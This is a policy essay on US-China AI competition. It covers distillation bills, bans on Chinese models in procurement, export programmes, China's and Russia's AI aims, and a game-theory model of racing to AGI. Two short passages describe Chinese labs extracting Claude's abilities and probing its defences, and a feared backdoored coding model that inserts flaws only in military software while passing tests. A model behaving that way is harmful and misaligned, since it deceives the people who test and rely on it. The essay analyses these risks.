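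The main objection is that the bill defines an attack too broadly. Using a false identity counts, but so does simply breaking a model owner's terms against training other models on its answers. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who does this, wherever they are based, so a Swedish start-up that trained a small model on Claude's answers could qualify. In the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 何 (2026) points out that terms of service are private contracts that companies can change at will, and reports proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company. These changes would improve the bill, because AI companies would otherwise write part of the test for federal sanctions and supply much of the evidence.

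Fedasiuk similarly wants to punish the fraud, not the technique, and thinks the government already has the powers to do this. Bessent seems to agree that it has them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes him as writing in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft.

But the Entity List might not achieve much. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on it in January 2025, under the name Zhipu. Z.AI has released several strong models since then, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude while it was on the list. A listing restricts what suppliers can send to a company, and Chinese developers already need a licence for the best chips. Freezing assets would harm a company like Alibaba more than a listing would, because it has investors and customers around the world.

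Two other bills would help American companies defend themselves. One would let AI developers share more information about attacks, according to the announcement from Rep. George Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. MeriTalk reports in *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* that the other would have NIST work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one.

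### What a lead is worth if rivals can copy part of it

Distillation is one reason following costs so much less than leading. The 150 billion tokens in the earlier estimate would cost under $4 million, not counting the questions, at Anthropic's list price of $25 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6.

Nobody has measured how much longer the American lead would be without distillation. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind. Without distillation, they would be about nine months behind if it has closed a quarter of the gap that would otherwise exist, and 14 months behind if it has closed half.

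A developer can avoid being copied by withholding its best model. If it finishes a model in January and releases it in April, rivals can't query it until April, but the developer loses three months of sales that could have paid for chips. Its competitors may release something similar in the meantime. Moonshot's switch to Google's and Meta's models shows that one company's caution achieves little while others keep selling, since a slightly worse model is still useful to distil from. Withholding models also keeps them from American businesses and scientists, and gives foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese ones. Fedasiuk adds that if American companies offered only models nobody could distil, they would protect two or three frontier developers at the expense of everyone else who builds on their work.

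Controlling access more strictly costs less. Anthropic says that Z.AI first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found the defences too difficult to get past and moved on to an older model, Opus 4.6. But if the three agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot still got useful data from Fable 5. Such defences probably delay the copying of the most sensitive abilities by some months.

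Distillation doesn't work on a model that its developer keeps private. If a company used an automated AI researcher only inside its own laboratory, a rival couldn't query it and would have to steal it or build its own. Distillation would then keep rivals close on public products while the leader pulled ahead in private.

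## Laws and procurement rules that favour domestic models

Chip controls, security for model weights and defences against distillation aim to keep American technology away from China. Other measures discourage Americans from using Chinese models, or help American companies sell their own models abroad. Supporters of these measures want to stop hostile governments from influencing American systems or collecting data through them, give American developers steady customers, and make other countries depend on American AI. A measure that serves one of these aims may do little for the other two.

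### The No Adversarial AI Act

Members of both parties introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House and the Senate on 25 June 2025. It covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but in practice it is about China, because the other three have no model that an American agency would want to buy.

Under the Senate version, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that assesses risky suppliers, would have 60 days to list AI that a foreign adversary produced or developed. The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. A company could have its product removed if it certified that no foreign adversary had developed it and the council accepted the evidence. The bill counts a company as an adversary entity if it is based in one of the four countries, or if owners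 from those countries hold at least 20% of it or direct or control it.

Agencies would then have to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the listed AI. This is softer than the flat ban described in the press, because an agency could arguably consider a model and keep it. But the bill also lets agency heads make exceptions for research, testing and training, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and mission-critical functions. These exceptions would be unnecessary unless the drafters expected agencies to drop the listed AI in all other cases. MeriTalk reported that an exception would need approval from Congress and the budget office, but the Senate text requires only written notice.

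The bill also leaves unclear what counts as Chinese AI. Anysphere, an American company, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. The bill doesn't specify whether an agency could buy Composer 2, and the 20% test wouldn't resolve this because it is based on who owns the supplier, not where its model came from.

Both versions of the No Adversarial AI Act were still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of its sponsors, had offered much the same text as an amendment to the 2026 defence bill, but Congress enacted a narrower measure.

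### What is already law

The defence authorisation act of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove certain AI from its systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, but summaries of the act differ on which AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says the ban covers DeepSeek, its funder High Flyer, and systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, says the firm ban covers only DeepSeek and companies linked to High Flyer, while the defence secretary merely has to consider issuing guidance on other Chinese developers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, supports Kraus's reading because its definition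 of the banned AI names only DeepSeek and High Flyer.

The ban is broader for those two companies. The law firm Freshfields notes that it covers successor models, companies in which High Flyer indirectly owns 20%, and contractors and subcontractors who use the AI in defence work. The secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as research or counterintelligence. A separate section of the act requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

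Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that US civilian agencies have dropped DeepSeek under an order from the Department of Homeland Security. Texas, New York and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

Nearly all of these rules name DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer when officials wrote them. By mid-2026 Moonshot and Z.AI had stronger models. The Institute for Law & AI compares the DeepSeek ban with the 2019 defence act's ban on Huawei and ZTE, but a new AI company can overtake the leading one in months, while a new telecoms equipment maker takes years to build. A list that officials update every 180 days, as the No Adversarial AI Act proposes, would suit AI better.

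The main federal guidance on buying language models doesn't mention nationality. A White House budget office memo of December 2025 requires models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce this. The templates give contractors 15 business days to respond to a complaint about a model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A model trained to avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre would probably fail the truth-seeking requirement. But American models must meet the same requirements, and the memo exempts national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

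### Keeping data and hidden flaws out of government

The Act's sponsors were responding to reports that DeepSeek stores American users' data in China, according to ExecutiveGov. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that a senior US official had concluded that DeepSeek might be supporting China's military and intelligence services.

Banning DeepSeek's app stops it from sending users' data to China. Data security is a much weaker reason to ban open-weight models, because an agency can run one on its own servers without sending anything to China. Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models, and only through approved American providers.

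The remaining worry is the model's own behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China warned in a joint report on 20 November 2026 that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary tests may miss. For example, a coding model could write secure code in every test and insert a flaw only when it recognises military software, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights.

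For government systems, this seems a good enough reason for a ban. American models are available, agencies can afford them, and one hidden flaw could do great damage. The argument is weaker for a company that wants a chatbot to reschedule deliveries.

A ban on using Chinese models also doesn't stop attackers from using them. The committees describe how someone broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been just as exposed if they had used only American AI.

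### Whether the government is a steady customer

Excluding Chinese models from federal procurement gives American developers little extra business, because agencies already bought few of them. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were together worth at most $800 million, or about 0.3% of a year's private American AI investment. Extending the exclusion to contractors would matter more, since most of the country's largest companies sell to the government.

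Government demand hasn't been steady either, and a preference for American models doesn't protect any one company from losing its contract. After Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use, the government told every federal agency to stop using its models, and Anthropic was still fighting its supply-chain designation in court in October. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would write similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. If Congress passed it, a developer would have less need to risk its contract by negotiating those limits itself.

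### The American AI exports programme

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI. *Commerce Department Seeks Proposals for Full-Stack AI Export Packages* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department launched the programme in October 2025 and asked companies for proposals in March 2026.

The American AI Exports Program aims to sell AI as a package. A foreign health ministry, for example, could buy chips, data systems, a model, medical software and security from one American-led group, instead of combining Huawei chips with an Alibaba model. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a standing consortium has to offer all five layers and name at least one target country or region. Foreign companies can join unless they are Chinese. The Commerce Department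 presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American, and it favours markets where Washington could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

Approved groups may get introductions to foreign governments, faster export-licence reviews and access to federal credit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) also provides for consortia formed for a single deal, which need to offer only the layers the buyer wants.

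In November 2026 the department chose 19 companies to lead 33 consortia (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). The programme, now called American SI Exports, also includes Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Sixteen months after Trump's order, the programme had produced a list of approved sellers, but the list does not show whether sales had increased.

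Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The risk is serious because Microsoft and IBM already sell in most of the world. The programme's most valuable benefit may be faster licence reviews, since BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to more countries.

Even successful exports may not create much dependence, because a government that fears being cut off can keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, and nobody can take back weights it has already downloaded. A full package is still harder to replace than a model alone, because staff and software adapt to it.

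A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer cuts the customer off, which weakens the House committees' warning about dependence on China. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. But Huawei's customers also relied on the company for repairs and updates. The committees are right that models are harder to trace than radio towers, because a company can modify and rename a model. China could also withhold future models, and has reportedly considered doing so with its best ones. That would hurt customers, though they could then switch to American models.

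### The dispute over Kimi K3

Four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to revive earlier attempts at de facto bans on foreign open-weight models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the story and quotes Chinese experts who expected a ban to backfire.

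Fedasiuk recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones, and that the investor Bill Gurley defended open models as good competition. Huang had an interest in this, since cheap models create demand for chips whoever makes the models. Officials on the other side worried about security and about the distillation alleged by the government.

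American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. The House committees found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families. The committees, which favour restrictions, also found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

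A ban on private use would therefore cost American companies money. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a year running a Chinese model, and the closest American substitute costs three times as much. The start-up would pay $2 million more a year and would also have to adapt and test the new model. Much of this money would go to American AI developers, so the ban would work like a subsidy paid by other American companies. Chinese developers would lose little revenue for now, because a company that runs free weights on an American cloud service usually pays the cloud service, not the developer. That could change, since some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

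Banning models that anyone can download could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, Kyle Chan of Brookings said, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Daniel Remler of CNAS said the administration might worry about harming start-ups. Both thought it more workable to discourage government contractors from using Chinese AI and to publish what is known about the risks.

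The House committees' report also recommends restrictions short of a general ban. Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

### Paying for American open-weight models

The committees first recommend building an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models in full. That is less than the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, so competing with Kimi would take much more.

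Subsidies for open-weight American models have an advantage over bans on Chinese ones, because they reward companies for switching instead of penalising them for not switching. But Chinese developers can download the American weights too. This matters little if the subsidised model only matches what China already has. If it were much better, the government would be paying to shorten its own country's lead. A free American model would also take customers from closed American models, whose revenue funds frontier research.

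### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. Bills lapse if they haven't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the No Adversarial AI Act would have to start again. Gary Peters, its Democratic sponsor in the Senate, is retiring and would not be there to reintroduce it.

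Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the two Republicans who led the House investigation, will lose their chairmanships weeks after publishing their recommendations. This may be more likely to delay a wider ban than to prevent one, because both parties have supported restrictions on Chinese AI.

The 2027 defence bill is the most likely route for new legislation before January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that the bill will carry technology and supply-chain provisions that can't pass alone, and that it will probably become law despite disputes over spending and Iran. The paper also reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts. They could use that oversight to ask how the government came to treat an American AI company as a supply-chain risk.

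### Whether any of this helps to reach AGI first

None of these measures gives an American lab a better training method, but supporters reply that labs use sales revenue and usage data to develop the next model. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the consultancy American Global Strategies, argues that the contest depends largely on who can innovate and spread AI around the world fastest.

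The argument about revenue is correct, but the exports programme would have to create many billions of dollars in sales that wouldn't otherwise happen before it changed how fast the frontier moves. If it brought an American lab $1 billion in extra sales and half was left after costs, the lab could buy about 16,700 H100s at $30,000 each. In 90 days, those chips could do roughly three-quarters of GPT-5's estimated training compute. But $500 million is less than 0.2% of the private money invested in American AI in a year. Supporters could answer that investors put up this money because they expect AI companies to have customers all over the world, and that losing those markets to China would make investors more cautious. This is plausible, but it would take years to have much effect.

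The data are probably worth less. AI companies generally promise in their standard business terms not to train on customers' data, and a foreign government buying AI for its hospitals or army is unlikely to accept looser terms.

These laws and rules matter more if Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology widely rather than inventing it first. But on that view, a broad ban on Chinese models could do harm, because cheap models help ordinary American companies adopt AI.

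## What China and Russia are pursuing

The last premise of the race argument is that a rival is also racing to AGI, and by "rival" American planners mostly mean China. But the Chinese government, which writes the plans and pays for much of the chip industry, may not want the same thing as the companies that train AI models.

### China's official plans

In 2017 the Chinese government published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, describes it as a programme for using AI in manufacturing, medicine, research, education and public services. He told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to speed up the rest of the economy, "not to achieve AGI".

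The State Council, China's cabinet, followed this in August 2025 with "AI Plus". *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) calls it an umbrella strategy covering six areas: science and technology, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Applications in these areas include factory robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and care for the elderly.

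The science area of AI Plus is the part most relevant to the race argument, because it includes automated research and development. AI that can do research on batteries might also be able to do research on AI, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. But a government that wanted an intelligence explosion would probably concentrate its scarce chips on AI research, and AI Plus spreads them across the whole economy.

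The five-year plan adopted in 2026 continues this policy. A passage quoted in Sina's *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势* (2026) calls for making the most of China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and many possible uses for AI, and for "deepening and expanding" AI Plus. Chan adds that robots are a major priority and quotes the plan's call for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially on chips.

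China's official position is that safety should accompany AI development without holding it up. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, describes AI Plus in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* as a flywheel in which innovation leads to new uses, which lead to more innovation. It argues that the flywheel needs a "safety core" if growth is to last. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, similarly describes the objective as seizing the opportunities while guarding against unchecked development.

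### The state security minister's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described the dangers in much more detail on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers.

One of Chen's lines reads differently depending on the translation. In Mint's account, Chen concluded that whoever masters AI will have "grasped the pulse of the times", which sounds like a race with one winner. In Cowhig's translation, Chen says this of those who seize the opportunities in new economic sectors such as AI, which several countries could do at once. Chen was summarising Xi Jinping's earlier statements at that point rather than announcing a new goal.

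Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) sets out the six risks he listed:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos and bots to undermine the political system.
2. Hacking becomes cheaper and easier.
3. Secrets leak on a larger scale.
4. Countries that lead in AI use technology controls to hold others back.
5. AI disrupts the way society is governed.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

Chen, China's intelligence chief, saw the risks of AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign rivals, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He did not list the risk of an AI escaping human control. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) contrasts this with the American debate, where that fear is prominent. Chen mentioned American models, including Claude Mythos, as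 a threat to China's computer networks. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI safety may be referring to political threats such as deepfakes of Party leaders.

Chen's remarks on war give more support to the idea of a race. He wrote that whoever uses algorithms to get finer sensing, better judgement and more precise strikes will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cited the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. This is a reason to compete hard in military AI, but targeting and intelligence software don't require AGI. He proposed more Party control, closer monitoring of AI risks, and more research on chips and other core technologies.

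### What Chinese companies want and can afford

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. Chan testified that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve it, and two research institutes in Beijing openly aim for it. However, an organisation can state this goal without having the means to reach it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and few of those programmes can have had the resources to succeed.

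Company spending is better evidence. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $162 billion each, which is nine times Alibaba's yearly amount. Some of the American spending isn't for AI, and construction is cheaper in China, but neither is likely to explain a ninefold difference.

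Chinese developers have responded by getting more out of each chip. Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. A model that has a trillion weights but uses only 5% of them per token needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

They also store weights less precisely. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking uses four bits for many of its weights, where 16 is common. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at four, so the four-bit weights fit into the memory of eight H100s instead of 32. Chan notes that in some research, extremely low precision made models worse.

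This work on efficiency lowers the cost of AI for factories and hospitals, as AI Plus requires. But it would help a developer aiming for AGI just as much, because a company that needs fewer chips for each copy of an automated researcher can run more copies. The work is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies have modest aims.

Chinese models have also been widely adopted. Chan reports that they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite being uncomfortable with them, because they cost 5% as much as American ones.

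### A Manhattan Project for chips

China has something like a Manhattan Project, but for chips rather than AGI. Chan uses the comparison for the national effort to build a supply chain that American controls can't cut off. China had planned since 2014 to lead in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Chan thinks the American restrictions on Huawei, and then the controls of 2022 and 2023, made this effort much more urgent.

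China's government has spent well over $100 billion on its chip industry in recent years, according to Mint. It supports companies that make chipmaking machines. China also has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, which isn't only for chips and has AI-powered robots as a key target.

Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, nearly four times the maximum that the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated it could make in 2025. Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to deliver 500,000. Both figures are targets, and each chip will probably remain well behind Nvidia's best.

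Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that ASML is not allowed to sell to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to use an older type of machine and print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass is another chance to spoil the chip. If a chip had 20 such layers and each pass ruined 1% of the chips, 82% would survive with one pass per layer, but only 45% would survive with four.

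China is trying to make the machines itself. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese version of the older type, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the newer type, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers hope to raise production of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

Electricity is much less of a problem for China. Edelman says China has more spare grid capacity than the United States and is adding more, while new American power sources take a long time to get connected to the grid. China's plentiful power partly makes up for its weaker chips. Huawei links hundreds of its Ascend chips into systems that perform well but use more power than comparable American ones, which matters less where power is plentiful.

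Security concerns may also help Chinese AI companies at home. Chen warned that Chinese users were causing large leaks of data abroad by processing sensitive information with foreign AI products. Americans say the same about DeepSeek, and this concern gives government offices in both countries a reason to buy domestic models.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chan says on the Brookings podcast that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously, but as something to spread through the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to both government policy and the limits on the industry. In The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?*, RAND's Karson Elmgren likewise says Beijing cares more about "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading".

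Some influential people in China describe the competition the same way. At a conference in Chengdu in January 2026, Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called it a marathon with a blurred finish line. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Global Times, 2026) reports his view that the winner will be the country that gets AI into wide use most efficiently, rather than the one that makes the breakthrough. This is close to Ding's theory of how great powers rise.

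Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to get to superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that claims that China is racing to superintelligence come almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They add that the United States has loosened its chip controls, which would be odd for a country in a race.

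The most direct claim that China is pursuing "AGI supremacy" is weak. It comes from the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race*, which cites a count of more than 250 state-backed AI data centres. A government would also build data centres to run AI in factories and hospitals. The article gets basic facts about American chip controls wrong, and the count comes partly from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to start its own AGI programmes.

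There are better reasons to doubt that China is staying out of a race to AGI. Judged only by its programmes, the American government wouldn't appear to be racing either. Its AI Action Plan leaves innovation to companies, and the Genesis Mission is about scientific research. The American push for AGI comes from private labs, so the Chinese government's plans are weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba will do. Edelman also thinks the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China", whereas American politicians often use it to justify policies after the fact.

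Chinese aims also depend on American progress. Mint reports that Xi wants technological and military parity with the United States. Parity doesn't require AGI today, but it would if the United States were about to get superintelligence. Researchers in China are already discussing superintelligence. A Fudan University report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), written for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference, is titled *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("shifting risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence").

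If Beijing changed its mind, it could act quickly, because its companies are only months behind. Suppose it gave one lab 75,000 Ascend chips, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 target, each half as fast as an H100. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for training GPT-5. Huawei might miss its target, a cluster of that size might not work well, and American labs are building much larger ones. Still, China's chip shortage doesn't rule out a frontier training run, though the government would have to choose which lab gets to do it.

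### How to tell the difference

Much of the evidence Americans cite that China is racing to AGI would exist even if it were not. The table compares some things outsiders might observe.

| Observation | China mainly wants AI in wide use | China is racing to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, power stations and data centres | Likely | Likely |
| Where the best chips go | Many companies and public services | One or two labs |
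| What labs do with them | Mostly serve customers | Mostly run experiments |
| The strongest models | On sale or free to download | Kept private once they can do AI research |
| Leading researchers | Publish and go to conferences | Fall silent |

Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that China is racing to AGI. She learns that it is spending heavily on chips, which she considers 95% likely if it is racing and 90% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise only to 21%. If she instead learns that a group of leading researchers has stopped publishing, which she considers 40% likely in a race and 5% likely otherwise, her estimate should rise to 67%.

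A halt in publishing can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal, so a sudden stop would be noticeable. Chan says they made up as much as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

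A single sign could still mislead. A company might stop publishing its model weights because it wants to charge for them. A secret project that took chips from other labs would delay their models. Some Chinese releases did slip in late 2026, but American limits on chips and distillation seem enough to explain those delays. Several signs at once would be much more worrying, especially if the government moved chips and senior staff to the same lab.

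On the evidence up to late 2026, the Chinese government doesn't seem to be racing to AGI. Some Chinese companies are trying to reach it, with far less money and fewer chips than the American labs. The fifth premise of the race argument therefore holds for the companies but probably not for the state. American planners can't assume the Chinese government will stay out of the race, but they have some influence over whether it does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if belief in a race takes hold.

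### Russia and the options of a state that can't lead

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has little prospect of leading. It has no model near the frontier, and its economy is about one-fifteenth the size of the US economy, which implies output of around $2 trillion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about a third of that.

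Russia is also short of compute. The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, leaving 10% for all other countries. The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits how much compute Russian companies can rent abroad.

Russia's cheapest option is to download other countries' open-weight models. Russian engineers could adapt a Chinese model for government or military use for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. They would worry about hidden flaws, as American officials do with DeepSeek, and they would depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work. Being six or seven months behind is tolerable for most purposes while progress is gradual, but it would matter far more if AI research sped up tenfold.

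Stealing a model could bring Russia closer to the frontier, but Russia would still have few chips to run it on. If Russia had 1% of the computing power in the top 500 systems, it could run one copy of a model for every 75 the United States could. That might be enough for a hacking campaign, which needs relatively few copies, but an automated research programme needs as many as possible. A stolen model would therefore probably help Russia's spies more than its AI industry.

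Russia could also try to slow the leaders down with cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, or with propaganda, which is cheaper. Mint reports that X found a Chinese network of 200,000 fake accounts, some of which were telling Americans that AI data centres were raising their electricity prices. Many Americans already dislike having data centres nearby, so it is hard to know whether this had any effect. Russia can also use its veto in the UN Security Council to block binding resolutions on AI.

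Russia's nuclear weapons matter most. If Fearon is right that superintelligence wouldn't enable a disarming strike on a state that maintains its nuclear forces well, Russia can remain independent without leading in AI. It could spend its money on protecting those forces instead of on a hopeless attempt to build AGI first.

But a government that relies on nuclear weapons because it is falling behind may handle them less safely. It might keep them on hair-trigger alert and might also let a machine decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent.

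## Whether racing pays when rivals can respond: RAND's model and deterrence by sabotage

A government that speeds up its AI programme may push a rival to speed up too, or to attack the programme before it succeeds. Either response could leave the government worse off than if it had not raced. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is likely.

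### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the race to one choice by each of two countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each picks either a baseline pace of AI development or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them then develops AGI.

The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A. The other can still adopt AGI once it exists, so it receives a payoff B, which is normally smaller than A. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both also lose an amount c, which stands for risks such as new weapons of mass destruction, conflict between great powers and AI that nobody can control.

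The table gives one country's expected payoff for each pair of choices.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country pays c whatever it does, so it might as well accelerate too and get its chance of being first back up to 50%. If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises the country's chance from 50% to 1 − x but brings on the cost c. That is worth doing if

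(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did, because when both accelerate, each still has the 50% chance it started with and also incurs c. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game, where each will accelerate if it expects the other to, but not otherwise.

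Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. (These numbers are not RAND's.) Accelerating alone then adds 24 points before subtracting the cost, c. If c is 10, a country gets 74 by accelerating alone and 60 if both keep to baseline, so both accelerate and get 50 each. If c is 30, a country gets only 54 by accelerating alone, so both can safely stay at 60 as long as they trust each other.

The gap between A and B matters as much as the risk. In these terms, weak security would discourage racing because theft raises B for the follower.

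The model assumes that both governments see the same payoffs, but the United States and China may not. Suppose China thinks that coming second is nearly as good as coming first and puts B at 80. With c at 10, it would keep to the baseline pace if the United States did, since accelerating alone would gain it only 6 points, less than c. But if the United States accelerated, China would follow, because it would then incur c anyway. An American government that accelerated because it expected China to do so would therefore start a race that China would not have started. This result assumes that accelerating has no additional downside for China. If a crash programme took money and chips worth more than 6 points to China in other uses, China would keep to the baseline pace even if the United States accelerated.

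### When the countries can change course

Governments can revise their pace from year to year, so they can punish each other for accelerating. In one repeated version of the model, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Each round has some chance of producing AGI, which ends the game.

This example uses the same numbers, with c at 10, and assumes that ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace. A country that breaks the truce gets a one-round head start, worth 24 points if AGI arrives in that round, but loses 10 points in whichever round AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, the head start is worth only 2.4 points on average, so breaking the truce leaves the country worse off. The country gains from breaking it only if the chance exceeds about 42%.

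A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Restraint can therefore last while AGI looks distant and each side can watch the other. It becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets close, or if secrecy might keep a country from discovering cheating until it has already lost. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize ways for the two countries to verify each other's pace.

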